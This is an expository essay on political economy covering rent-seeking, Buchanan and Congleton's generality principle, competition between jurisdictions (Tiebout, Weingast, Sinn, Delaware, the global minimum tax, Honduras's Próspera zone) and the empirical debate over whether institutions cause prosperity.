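Tullock noticed that people spend far less on winning privileges than the value of those privileges would suggest. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, reports that candidates, parties and other organizations spent about $3 billion on the American elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending about $1.8 trillion a year. Most of the contributions came from individuals in small amounts, and had little detectable effect on how legislators voted. The paper compares giving to a campaign with giving to charity. Spending on lobbying exceeds firms' campaign donations, but at the federal level it was still only about $4.4 billion in 2024, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of federal spending.

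Gary Becker's explanation would be that wasteful privileges lose in the competition between pressure groups. If a tax raises 100 for a group, taxpayers might lose 130, because they also work and invest less, while the group might gain only 90. Taxpayers then have more reason to fight the transfer than the group has to defend it, and their advantage grows with the waste. Becker concluded that this competition favours efficient policies. Donald Wittman reached a similar conclusion by arguing that voters are better informed, and politicians more closely watched, than most economists suppose.

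By Becker's reasoning, the sugar tariff should fail because it costs households 20 million and brings growers 15 million. Hillman and Ursprung cite work by Toke Aidt showing that this argument holds only if every group is organized and active, and Olson had explained why the households aren't. Hillman and Ursprung also object that Becker knew about the cost of lobbying but left it out of his social costs. But Becker is right that waste creates opponents, and the airlines' defeat in 1978 is easier to understand with his theory than with Stigler's.

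Tullock had two explanations of his own. One is that democratic politicians have to hide what they give away. In his example, a city that wants to please its bus drivers can't raise their pay, because voters would notice, so it creates jobs for drivers by running nearly empty buses. If, say, the drivers gain 10 while the city spends 40, people spend less on lobbying because the prize is only 10. Voters' vigilance therefore reduces lobbying but makes each favour more wasteful, so low spending on lobbying doesn't prove that policy is efficient.

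Tullock's other explanation is that members of a group leave the spending to each other. Suppose a law would be worth 1 to each of 100 supporters, and its defeat would be worth 1 to each of 100 opponents. If each group acted as a single player, the two groups would spend 50 in total. If each member decided alone what to give, the total would be only 0.5. Hillman and Ursprung conclude that rent-seeking should be heaviest in autocracies, where individuals deal directly with the ruler and don't need to hide their rewards.

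Recent studies partly resolve the puzzle. Karam Kang (2016) studied lobbying over American energy policy and estimated that it changed a bill's chance of passing very little, but returned over 130 per cent on average because the bills were worth so much. Average returns can be this high even when firms have no reason to spend more. In the two-player contest, each player spends 25 on an even chance of 100, an average return of 100 per cent, yet neither would gain by spending more. Official lobbying figures also leave out some spending on influence. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) found that American corporate foundations give more to charities in the districts of legislators who matter to the company. They estimated that this politically motivated giving equals about 35 per cent of federal lobbying.

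Even with that included, the spending is tiny compared with the stakes, so Krueger's assumption that people spend the whole rent competing for it looks wrong for rich democracies. The damage can still be large. Passengers lose an airline that would have charged half the price whether its rivals spent a million or the price of a lunch to keep it out. Marginal Revolution argues that the real harm from rent-seeking comes from insiders blocking technologies, and credits the argument to the economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott.

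Organized pressure also does good. Women won the vote and black Americans won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through long campaigns by groups that should rarely form under Olson's theory, since every member could have stayed at home and still shared the result. The Anti-Corn Law League, backed by rich manufacturers who expected to gain from freer trade, campaigned against the grain tariff that benefited British landowners, and Parliament repealed it in 1846. A society that suppressed all lobbying would have suppressed these campaigns too. Unlike the sugar growers, these groups sought to extend a right to everyone or end a privilege.

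### Treating everyone alike

Buchanan and Roger Congleton tried to turn that difference into a constitutional rule. In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), they proposed letting a majority do as it likes as long as its laws treat everyone alike. They called this the generality principle and meant it to apply to taxes and spending as well as criminal law.

Suppose two of three citizens can vote to take 30 from the third. Collection wastes 10, and they share the other 20. If majorities keep changing, each citizen wins 10 two times in three and loses 30 the third time, an average loss of more than 3 a round. Under the generality principle, any tax must fall on everyone. Each citizen would pay 30 and get 20 back, so nobody has a reason to propose the transfer or lobby for it, and the rule works without anyone having to catch lobbyists. But if a dam costs each of them 10 and is worth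 15 to each, all three still vote for it.

A 20 per cent tax on all income, with the revenue paid out in equal grants, would pass the test, but the same tax with an exemption for farmers would fail. An extra 10 per cent on high incomes would also fail, because a majority could then vote for a rate that only a minority pays.

The last example shows why the rule is hard to define. A fee of 1,000 from every adult treats people alike, as does a fixed percentage of income. A defender of progressive taxes can say that they do too, since everyone with the same income pays the same tax. Buchanan and Congleton prefer the percentage because it limits what majorities can do to minorities, but that choice doesn't follow from the word "alike". The rule is even harder to define for spending, because a flood wall protects only the people near the river and a wheelchair allowance is no use to most citizens.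 If the law may give to whoever needs a thing, lobbyists will try to have the need defined to fit their clients, much as the German tariff was worded to fit Swiss cows.

The generality rule can also block improvements that everyone wants. Wicksell's three villagers could agree on their bridge only by paying unequal shares, which the rule would forbid. Buchanan and Congleton could answer that unequal shares are safe only when everyone must consent, and that generality is meant for governments that decide by majority. That answer is reasonable, but it means voters have to give up some worthwhile projects to avoid being exploited by a majority.

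Adopting the rule is difficult because the people who must vote for it include those who hold privileges, and each would like everyone else's abolished first. Nobody gains much by campaigning for a rule that benefits all, and where rents keep armed men peaceful, abolishing the rents may be dangerous. A reform that removes many privileges at once is more likely to be adopted, since each group gets something in return for what it loses. The American Tax Reform Act of 1986, for example, closed many exemptions and cut the top rate on income from 50 to 28 per cent, though Congress added new exemptions over the following decades.

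Some American states put a version of the rule into their constitutions. In the early 1840s eight states defaulted on their debts, many of which had paid for canals, railways and banks. Indiana was one of them, and its 1851 constitution barred the legislature from creating business corporations by special act, so that anyone could form one under a general law. That ban has lasted, probably because legislators can't amend a constitution unnoticed, as they can when they add an exemption to a tax bill. The constitution also restricted laws that favour particular places, but the legislature got around this by writing laws for cities within a population range that includes only one city.

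## Does competition between jurisdictions produce better rules?

A single household has little reason to fight the sugar tariff, but it can leave a town whose schools or taxes it dislikes. Economists call this exit, and people can also exit by moving only their money or a company's legal registration. A government that loses residents and revenue when it makes bad rules has a reason to make better ones, even if nobody involved is public-spirited.

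### Choosing a town

Wicksell's villager had a reason to understate what the bridge was worth to him. Economists in the 1950s thought this problem ruled out any market in public goods such as police protection. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, answered that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. A couple with children may pick a town that spends heavily on schools, while someone else picks one with a municipal golf course. No mayor has to ask residents what they would pay, because people who want the same services gather in the same place. This result depends on seven conditions:

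| Condition | Does it hold in practice? |
|---|---|
| People can move freely to the town that suits them best | No, moving is expensive |
| They know what each town offers and charges | Partly |
| They have many towns to choose from | Around large cities, less often elsewhere |
| Jobs don't restrict where they live | No, except for people such as pensioners |
| No town's services help or harm another town | No |
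| Each set of services has a best number of residents | Roughly, where something such as a beach is fixed |
| Towns below that number recruit residents, and towns above it discourage them | Roughly, but towns also choose whom to recruit |

Tiebout knew that several of these assumptions were unrealistic. He avoided the problem of jobs by assuming that everybody lived on dividends, and he acknowledged that one town's services can benefit another, as when a town sprays its elm trees against disease. The cost of moving matters most. If a move costs a family 2,000 and it expects to stay in the new town for twenty years, its current town can waste nearly 100 of the family's taxes each year before the family gains by leaving.

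The last condition raises another difficulty, because the freedom to leave a town is of little use to people whom other towns won't admit. One of Tiebout's examples of a place that needed residents was Levittown, a housing development near New York whose builder refused to sell to black families. Many suburbs now keep poorer people out by requiring large plots.

Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, credits the economist Wallace Oates with giving the theory empirical content. Oates's 1969 study of New Jersey towns found that buyers paid more for houses where schools spent more, and less where property taxes were higher. But this also means that an owner who leaves a badly run town has to sell at a loss, so he can't escape the cost of its mistakes by moving.

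### Exit, voice and discovery

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted exit with voice, meaning complaint, protest and voting. Nigeria's railways had puzzled him because they stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the lorries had taken the customers who would have complained most, while the state covered the railways' losses. Exit therefore improves a government only if losing people hurts those in charge, and it can remove the people best able to demand improvement.

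Viktor Vanberg and Wolfgang Kerber (1994) applied Hayek's idea of competition as discovery to rules. In their account, nobody knows in advance which bankruptcy law or school system will work best, whereas Tiebout's towns offer known services to people with settled tastes. Governments therefore try different rules, watch where people and firms go, and copy what succeeds. A mistake also does less harm in one province than in a whole country. But the process favours whatever attracts people who can move, and a province can attract factories by letting them pollute a river that flows into the next province. Vanberg and Kerber therefore expected competition among jurisdictions, like competition among firms, to serve people only under suitable rules.

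### Market-preserving federalism

Barry Weingast tried to specify such rules in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995). He called a federation "market-preserving" if it has several levels of government with separate responsibilities and meets four other conditions. Lower governments must control local economic policy, or they have no means of competing. They must belong to a common market, so that they can't shut out each other's goods. They must cover their spending from their own revenue, because a province that expects a bailout can support failing firms indefinitely. And the central government must not be able to take back their powers at will.

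Weingast thought eighteenth-century England met these conditions in practice, though it had no federal constitution. The settlement of 1688 had limited the Crown's power to regulate the domestic economy, and local magistrates enforced old restrictions unevenly. Manufacturers could avoid towns with strong guilds by setting up in places such as Manchester and Birmingham.

With Gabriella Montinola and Yingyi Qian, he found a similar pattern in China after 1978. Many provinces had contracts with the central government to hand over an agreed amount of revenue and keep much of the rest, so local officials gained when businesses grew. They founded enterprises, courted foreign investors and copied policies that had worked in Guangdong, the province next to Hong Kong.

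China fits the theory only partly. Provinces often blocked each other's goods, and state banks rescued failing firms. The central government also rewrote the revenue rules in 1994, raising its share of revenue from under a quarter to more than half in a year, yet the economy kept growing. Either limits on the central government matter less than Weingast thought, or growth had other causes, such as the Communist Party promoting officials whose regions did well. Household registration also made it hard for rural people to settle in cities, so local governments had more reason to please investors than farmers.

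### Sinn's selection principle

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn doubted that competition between states could work like competition between firms. In *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition* (1997), he argued that states took on the tasks at which markets had failed. If governments have to compete for people and capital, this brings the market back into those tasks, and it will probably fail again.

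Sinn (2002), in *The New Systems Competition*, illustrates this with insurance against an unlucky life. No company can sell it, because by the time a person is old enough to sign a contract, he already knows much of his luck. A welfare state can provide it by taxing the fortunate and supporting the unfortunate. But if people can move once they know which group they are in, each country gains by treating the fortunate slightly better than its neighbours do, and the unfortunate slightly worse. When every country does this, nobody moves, and every country provides less insurance than its citizens would have chosen behind a veil of uncertainty.

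Bank supervision can fail in a similar way. If many of a bank's creditors live abroad and can't judge how risky the bank is, a lenient supervisor lets the bank's owners gain at those creditors' expense.

Two towns competing for the same 100 workshops illustrate how a race between governments can end. The workshops all move to whichever town taxes them less, or divide evenly if the taxes are equal. Each town wants a school that costs 150 a year and can raise money only by taxing workshops. If both towns charge 3 per workshop, each has 50 workshops and collects the 150 it needs for its school.

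If one town cuts its tax to 2.9, it attracts all 100 workshops and collects 290, while the other collects nothing. The other can then cut to 2.8 and attract all 100 itself. Undercutting by 0.1 raises a town's revenue until the tax reaches about 0.2, when each town has 50 workshops and collects 10. Both schools close, although each town wanted its school and neither made a mistake.

If residents can tax themselves, they may keep the school open, but they pay for all of it. Sinn expected residents to end up paying even for roads and harbours that businesses use. Once a harbour exists, serving one more ship costs almost nothing, so rival ports push the fee down until it no longer covers the cost of building the harbour. As with the gasworks, people who can't leave have to pay the difference.

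Real workshops don't move to save 0.1 in tax. If moving cost each of them the equivalent of 2 a year, a town would have to cut its tax below 1 to attract the other's workshops. It would then collect less than 100, so both towns would keep the tax at 3 and keep their schools. But the same moving cost also lets a town charge more than 3 and waste the extra revenue.

### What decides the result

If the towns instead spend the 150 on banquets for their mayors, the arithmetic is the same, but competition ends a waste of public money. Brennan and Buchanan welcomed tax competition for this reason in *The Power to Tax* (1980), which assumes that a government will raise as much revenue as it can. Sinn assumes that governments pursue their citizens' welfare, and he denies that the modern European state is a tool of a ruling class. Each conclusion follows from its assumption, but real governments both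 provide useful services, such as schools, and waste money.

Sinn's principle also applies only to what states do because markets failed. Many rules exist because somebody lobbied for them, and competition that undermined India's import licences would have benefited Indians. Sinn accepts that competition forces inefficient governments to become more efficient, but objects that a policy can be efficient for one country and still harm others.

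Competition is most likely to improve a rule when the rule's burdens fall on the people who choose it and those it harms can leave. If a town bans new bakeries, its residents pay more for bread and some may move to the next town, so the town has a reason to reconsider. A lenient bank supervisor harms foreigners, who have no vote and don't know when to withdraw their money if they can't tell which banks are safe. In the example of the two towns, the workshops can leave but the schoolchildren can't, so competition favors the workshops.

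### Company law in Delaware

An American company can register in any state, regardless of where it does business, and the law of the state where it registers governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware has about a million people but is the legal home of roughly two thirds of the 500 largest American companies, and it gets about a quarter of its revenue from company registrations.

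William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that competition between states for incorporations produced a "race for the bottom". Managers choose where a company incorporates, so states compete by relaxing managers' duties. A manager who owns 1 per cent of a company and uses a lax law to take 10 from it gains 9.9, because the other shareholders bear all but 0.1 of the loss. Cary wanted federal minimum standards.

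Roberta Romano, also a law professor, replied in *Law as a Product* (1985) that investors will offer less for a company's shares if its managers choose bad law. The lower share price makes it harder to raise money and easier for someone to buy the company and dismiss the managers. She found that share prices tended to rise when companies announced a change of legal home. She also argued that Delaware can credibly promise to keep its law attractive because it depends so heavily on the fees.

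Later evidence does not strongly support either side. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth about 5 per cent more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that this premium existed only among smaller companies and disappeared after 1996. Neither study can show what company law would be like if states didn't compete, since all the states they compare are competing.

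Romano's argument is strongest for a founder selling shares to the public for the first time, because he loses money himself if a bad law makes investors pay less for them. It is weaker when the managers of an established company want to reincorporate it elsewhere. Lucian Bebchuk, another law professor, took a middle position in 1992, expecting competition to produce good rules where managers and shareholders want the same thing and poor ones where managers can gain at shareholders' expense.

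Recent events have tested these views. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion, and Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June. SpaceX also moved to Texas, and Dropbox, Roblox and The Trade Desk moved to Nevada. In March 2025 Delaware amended its law to let a controlling shareholder protect most deals with the company from lawsuits by getting approval from either independent directors or the other shareholders. Courts had required both. The amendments also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The state's supreme court restored Musk's pay in December 2025 and upheld the amendments early in 2026.

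Texas went further in 2025 by letting public companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3 per cent, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars at the company's market value.

Cary would have predicted most of this. In Romano's favour, Tesla's shareholders approved the move to Texas even without counting Musk's votes, and most large companies have stayed in Delaware. But Delaware and Texas both competed by limiting lawsuits against the people who control companies, the area where Bebchuk expected competition to work worst.

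### Taxing companies that can move

Capital can leave a country quickly. Sinn reports that Germany had a long-term capital inflow of DM 3 billion in the year before it announced a 10 per cent tax on interest in 1987, and an outflow of DM 95 billion in the year after. The government repealed the tax four months after introducing it. When the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 46 to 34 per cent in 1986, many other countries cut theirs too.

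Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the average corporate tax rate fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to about 24 per cent in recent years. But corporate tax revenue has roughly kept pace with national output, partly because governments removed exemptions and profits grew. Sinn predicted that European countries would dismantle their welfare states. They have not done so, although he expected it to take decades.

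In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a company pays only 5 on a profit of 100 in one country, another country where it operates, usually its parent company's home country, can collect the missing 10. The company no longer gains from the low rate, so the first country may as well collect 15 itself. Ireland, which once attracted companies with a rate of 10 per cent, now charges large multinationals 15.

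The European Union, Britain and Japan were among the first to apply the rules, from 2024, but the United States did not adopt them. In 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States, and Congress considered taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. These groups must still pay any minimum tax a country charges on profits earned within its borders.

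The agreement also allows subsidies and some tax credits linked to real investment. Sinn had warned that if countries harmonized their company taxes, they would compete by oversupplying infrastructure instead, so limiting one form of competition may require limiting others.

### Próspera

In 2009, the economist Paul Romer proposed "charter cities", in which a poor country would set aside empty land, write new rules for it, perhaps with a foreign government as guarantor, and let people move there if they liked the rules. Honduras passed a law for such zones in 2011, but its Supreme Court struck it down in October 2012. According to *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, published by PeaceLink, a campaigning site hostile to the zones, Congress removed four dissenting judges that December. Congress then created a new kind of zone, the ZEDE, and the court upheld the new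 framework in 2014.

The *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, recounts what followed. Honduras Próspera, a company registered in Delaware, obtained a zone on the island of Roatán in 2017. The zone's charter provided for tax incentives, its own police and its own arbitration service. The ZEDE law stated that, if repealed, it would stay in force for at least ten years for investors with a stability agreement. The company signed such an agreement in 2021, though Honduras denies being bound by it. Congress repealed the law in April 2022, under a new president, Xiomara Castro. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the framework unconstitutional, with effect from its beginning.

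The company had already begun an arbitration case in 2022. It was claiming $10.7 billion in March 2025 (Mealey's, *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim*, 2025) and now claims about $1.6 billion (Law360, *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal*, 2026). In March 2026 the tribunal refused to decide Honduras's latest objections separately, so the case is proceeding to the merits. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024 and rejoined in August 2026 (Mason, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, 2026).

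Firms in the zones still operate, but without the legal framework that attracted them, according to La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*. Próspera's chief executive told the newspaper that there were about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs at the peak. On 21 September 2026 the state's legal office filed a criminal complaint against two people linked to the zone, accusing them of treason and usurping public functions. Próspera, which is not accused, proposed talks the next day, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

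The dispute is over whether a legislature may withdraw a rule system that investors chose. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) argues that a state can bind itself, and claims a right to fifty years of legal stability. It bases this claim partly on a promise in Honduras's treaty with Kuwait that it says also covers American investors. An investor can't take a building with him when he leaves, so before he builds it he needs a promise that the next Congress can't cancel without compensation, and lenders to the Stuart kings needed similar protection.

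The opposing argument is that a majority in 2013 had no right to take control away from later voters for half a century, particularly after Congress had removed judges who blocked it. The Honduran lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos told La Prensa that the Supreme Court may annul laws retroactively, but he accepted that people who invested while the law was in force have grounds for a claim abroad.

The zone's investors and tenants chose its rules, but the rules also burden other people. Residents of the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock protested in 2020 that nobody had properly consulted them, and Honduran taxpayers would have to pay any damages. The company wants the tribunal to restore its position or, failing that, to award damages based on the income it expected. Compensation for money already spent seems easier to defend than compensation for decades of expected profit, because it protects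 people who relied on the law while letting later voters change it at a known price.

### Rules for the competition

Competition between rule systems itself needs rules to stop governments from shifting burdens onto outsiders or blocking trade. Rules are also needed to settle what a government owes people who relied on a rule it later changes. Some limits on competition already exist. American states can't tax each other's goods at the border, and federal law requires public companies to disclose their accounts whichever state they register in. International standards for bank capital, which Sinn supports, limit how far supervisors can compete by being lenient.

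But a minimum standard can also work like the bakers' cartel. The two towns in the example would both agree to a minimum tax of 3, whether they wanted the money for schools or for banquets. Sinn himself warns that a central authority may do a worse job than the competition it replaces. Restricting particular kinds of harm to outsiders is therefore safer than requiring every government to have the same policy.

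Someone also has to enforce these rules against the competing governments. Weingast's federation needs a centre strong enough to keep the common market open but too weak to take over its members' powers. Countries have no such centre above them, and the United States won its exemption from the minimum tax after threatening to retaliate.

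## Does the evidence show that rules cause prosperity?

A government that copies a neighbour's laws usually assumes that those laws helped make the neighbour rich. Countries with more secure property do tend to have higher incomes. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson report that scores for protection against expropriation account for more than half of the variation in income per person across countries. But they also give several reasons why this correlation doesn't prove that the rules created the wealth.

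### Why correlation settles little

Rich countries can afford good courts and honest officials, so prosperity may produce good rules rather than result from them. Something else, such as climate or schooling, may produce both. The analysts who score institutions also know which countries are rich, and this may lead them to give those countries higher scores.

Many scores also measure play rather than rules. Suppose two countries each go ten years without seizing a factory. In one, the courts would have stopped a seizure, while in the other a dictator could have seized factories but chose not to. Both countries get the same high score, even though no rule would stop the dictator's successor from seizing them.

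To separate cause from effect, economists look for an instrument, meaning something that changed the rules in some places but has no other connection with incomes today.

### Where settlers died

Acemoglu and his co-authors used the death rate among Europeans in each colony to estimate how rules affect prosperity. Where Europeans could survive, many settled and demanded the rights they had at home. In Australia, for example, former convicts campaigned for jury trials and elections. Where Europeans died quickly, as in the Congo, colonial powers were more likely to set up "extractive" states designed to send wealth abroad. After independence, local elites often kept these institutions because they could now profit from them.

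People at the time knew about the risks. A British committee refused to send convicts to an island in the Gambia River because it expected too many of them to die. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 72 per cent of its European settlers died.

The study covers 64 former colonies and rates their protection against expropriation from 0 to 10. Where settler mortality was 2.7 times as high (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), the modern score is 0.61 points lower on average, and log income is about 0.57 lower, which means income is roughly 44 per cent lower. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the difference in scores accounts for the whole difference in income, and each extra point of protection raises log income by 0.57/0.61, or about 0.94.

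The estimate from the plain correlation is only 0.52. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is too low because the score is a crude measure of the institutions that matter, which weakens the correlation. Raising Nigeria's score to Chile's would roughly triple Nigeria's income according to the plain correlation, and could raise it as much as sevenfold according to the larger estimate. Chile was actually more than 11 times as rich. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

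This argument depends on settler mortality affecting income today only through institutions. If the diseases that killed settlers also keep local people poor, the estimated effect of institutions includes the effect of diseases such as malaria. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that local adults had largely acquired immunity. Local troops in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per thousand a year, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain, while British troops in the same places died at rates of 70 to 170. Many tropical areas were also richer and more densely settled in 1500 than the temperate areas Europeans later occupied, so their climate can't have made poverty inevitable.

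The results are weaker in some subsamples. Without the African countries, the estimate falls from 0.94 to 0.58, close to the plain correlation. Among African countries alone, the effect of the main measure is no longer statistically significant.

### The dispute over the death rates

In a comment on the paper, Albouy (2012) pointed out that only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned each of the other 36 a rate from a place they judged to have similar diseases.

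Some of these choices are hard to defend. The rates for seven countries, including Uganda and Angola, come from French campaigns in western Mali. Mali's own rate, 2,940 deaths per thousand a year, comes from a two-month yellow fever epidemic that killed about half of one expedition. (A rate can exceed 1,000 because it is calculated as if the army replaced each dead soldier.) The rates for 16 Latin American countries are based on 19 deaths among bishops. Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied the bishops' death rates by 4.25 to match the losses of French soldiers in Mexico.

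Albouy's more serious complaint is that the errors favour the theory. Soldiers on campaign drink dirtier water and die of disease more often than soldiers in barracks. The mortality rates for the United States and Canada come from barracks, while those for countries that are now poor and have insecure property come more often from campaigns. This makes countries with insecure property look deadlier to settlers than they were, so high mortality could correlate with bad institutions in the data even if disease had no influence on institutions.

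When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and allowed for campaigns and forced labourers, the estimated effect of mortality on the institutional score fell from 0.61 to 0.35, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.8. The method divides by this figure to estimate the effect of institutions on income, so if the figure might be zero, the estimate could be almost anything. Economists call this the weak instrument problem.

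In their 2012 reply, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson objected that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of their sample, despite plentiful nineteenth-century records of where Europeans died. They disputed his classification of campaigns in at least ten cases. They also showed that his preferred result depended largely on the Gambia, which had an extremely high death rate and a fairly good institutional score. When they capped every death rate at 250 per thousand, the relationship returned even in Albouy's smallest sample.

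The cap is sensible, since a place where a quarter of newcomers die each year will deter nearly everybody, and a higher rate can't deter many more. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint about campaigns, because the peacetime rate of 15 for the United States and the campaign rate of 71 for Mexico are both well below it. The study still makes it plausible that colonial institutions affected later incomes, but it is poor evidence for an effect as large as sevenfold.

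### Protection from the state and protection from each other

The term "institutions" covers rules that serve quite different purposes. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) distinguished between property rights institutions, which protect citizens from the government and powerful elites, and contracting institutions, which help private citizens enforce agreements with each other. Their preferred measure of property rights institutions was how far a country's rules constrain its chief executive. One measure of contracting institutions was the number of formal steps a creditor needs to collect on an unpaid cheque.

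They needed a separate instrument for each kind of institution. Of the two measures, settler mortality predicts only constraints on the executive, while whether a country inherited English or French law predicts only the number of steps needed to collect a cheque. Comparing former colonies on both measures, they found that an improvement of one standard deviation in property institutions raised income by 1.9 standard deviations. More cumbersome courts had no clear effect on income, investment or bank lending, but were associated with smaller stock markets.

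Acemoglu and Johnson explain the difference by what people can do to protect themselves. Suppose a lender wants to end the year with 105 for every 100 he lends. If 5 per cent of borrowers never repay, he has to charge about 10.5 per cent interest. If weak courts let 20 per cent escape, he has to charge about 31 per cent. Fewer people will borrow at that rate, but some will, and the lender can also ask for collateral or lend only to people he knows. None of this helps against a minister who takes whatever the lender has collected, because a higher interest rate gives the minister more to take. A contract can't restrain the minister either, since he controls the courts that would enforce it.

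In *Further Unbundling Institutions*, Braunfels (2016) divided the first category again. He found that institutions that make political elites accountable have strong effects on income. He found some evidence that rules protecting property also affect income, and no evidence that contracting institutions do.

These results count against North's view that the lack of low-cost contract enforcement was the main cause of stagnation. He may have overstated it, since the Maghribi traders managed long-distance trade with a court that gave victims little help. But Acemoglu and Johnson's main comparison covers only 51 countries and relies on the disputed mortality data. They got a similar result using population density in 1500 as the instrument, which answers Albouy but not everyone who doubts that colonial history affected prosperity only through institutions. Collecting on a cheque is also a narrow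 test of a court, because a firm that orders a custom-built turbine from a stranger may depend on courts much more than a moneylender does.

### Did settlers bring rules or schooling?

Edward Glaeser and three co-authors raised that doubt in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). Settlers brought their laws, but they also brought literacy, skills and a habit of building schools. Settler mortality predicts a country's schooling as well as its institutions, so we can't use it to determine which of the two made the country rich.

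They also objected that the usual scores don't measure lasting constraints. Singapore earned high marks for secure property under Lee Kuan Yew, though he could have chosen not to protect it. Measures closer to constitutional rules did little to predict later growth, while schooling in 1960 predicted it well. They concluded that poor countries often escape poverty through good policies, sometimes under dictators, and improve their political institutions afterwards.

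Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson treat the two Koreas as obvious evidence that institutions matter, since one people ended up with two economic systems and very different incomes. Glaeser and his co-authors point out that South Korea's boom began under Park Chung-hee, a military ruler whom the constitution hardly restrained. Korea is therefore good evidence that private property and markets produce more than central planning, but weak evidence that a country has to limit its ruler before it can grow.

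Acemoglu and Robinson, with Francisco Gallego, answered in 2014 by using a separate instrument for schooling, the presence of Protestant missionaries in the early twentieth century. With this instrument, the estimated effect of schooling fell to about what an extra year of school adds to a person's wages, while the effect of institutions remained large. This result depends on the assumption that missionaries changed schooling and nothing else. The sociologist Robert Woodberry had argued in 2012 that missionaries also encouraged newspapers, voluntary associations and eventually democracy, which would make them a cause of institutions too.

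The effects of schooling and rules on prosperity may be impossible to separate by comparing whole countries. People who can read are better able to police a government, and a government that expects to answer to them has more reason to build schools.

### Two sides of one border

Comparing neighbouring communities avoids many of the differences that exist between countries. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) studied the *mita*, a labour draft. From 1573 to 1812, Spain made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Every community on one side of a boundary had to send men, and those on the other side were exempt.

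Dell looked only at a stretch of the boundary where both sides had similar altitudes and ethnic groups. Records from just before 1573 show no differences in tax rates or population there. In recent surveys, households on the drafted side consumed about 25 per cent less, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common.

She traced the gap to land tenure. Spain restricted large estates in the drafted districts and promoted communal ownership to keep competitors away from its workers. Peru abolished communal tenure soon after the draft ended, but gave peasants no enforceable titles. Outsiders confiscated much of their land, and the districts suffered revolts and cattle theft. Outside these districts, landowners with secure property lobbied successfully for roads, which small farmers still use.

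Dell's study is better evidence than the settler study because it compares such similar places and traces some of the steps from the old rule to present poverty. It also complicates the usual lesson about secure property rights, since the secure owners were a landed elite who relied on attached labourers. Dell argues that these landowners shielded people from a state that would have treated them worse, and that small farmers with secure rights were never an alternative in Peru. But the draft changed the population as well as the rules. In 1689 the ratio of men to women was 22 per cent lower in the drafted districts, so some of today's gap may be due to people dying or fleeing.

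Colonial powers in Africa drew borders through the homelands of many ethnic groups. The Maasai, for example, live in both Kenya and Tanzania. In *National Institutions and Subnational Development in Africa* (2014), Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou compared the parts of such groups' homelands on either side of a border, using satellite images of light at night to estimate economic activity. If national institutions determine prosperity, the part in the better-governed country should be brighter.

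On average, the side of an African border with better national institutions was not brighter at night than the other side. National institutions made a difference near capital cities, but the effect faded with distance. This is probably because many African governments barely enforce their rules in remote areas, so people on both sides of the border live mainly under local customs and chiefs. The finding supports the distinction between a written rule and one that people follow. It also suggests that some cross-country studies attribute differences to national law that really come from local culture or institutions. But people and goods cross these borders easily, which may even out incomes between the two sides, and night lights are a rough measure of income where few homes have electricity.

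### What a land title changed

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued in *The Mystery of Capital* (2000) that the poor own houses and land they can't use as collateral because they lack legal title. With titles, he argued, they could borrow and start businesses. Governments and aid agencies spent heavily on this idea. A simple comparison of titled and untitled families can't test it, because more enterprising families may be more likely to obtain titles.

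Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky found a fairer comparison on the edge of Buenos Aires. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland that they believed belonged to the state, but it had private owners. The authorities later passed a law to buy the land and give it to the squatters. Some owners accepted the compensation, while others fought it in court for years. Whether a family got a title therefore depended on who had owned the ground under its house, which the families did not know when they chose their plots.

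In *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010), Galiani and Schargrodsky reported that families with land titles had built noticeably better houses than families without them, with sounder walls and roofs. Their households had about five members instead of six, and their children stayed in school longer. But earnings didn't rise, and the titles did little to improve access to credit, since only about 4 per cent of titled families obtained a mortgage.

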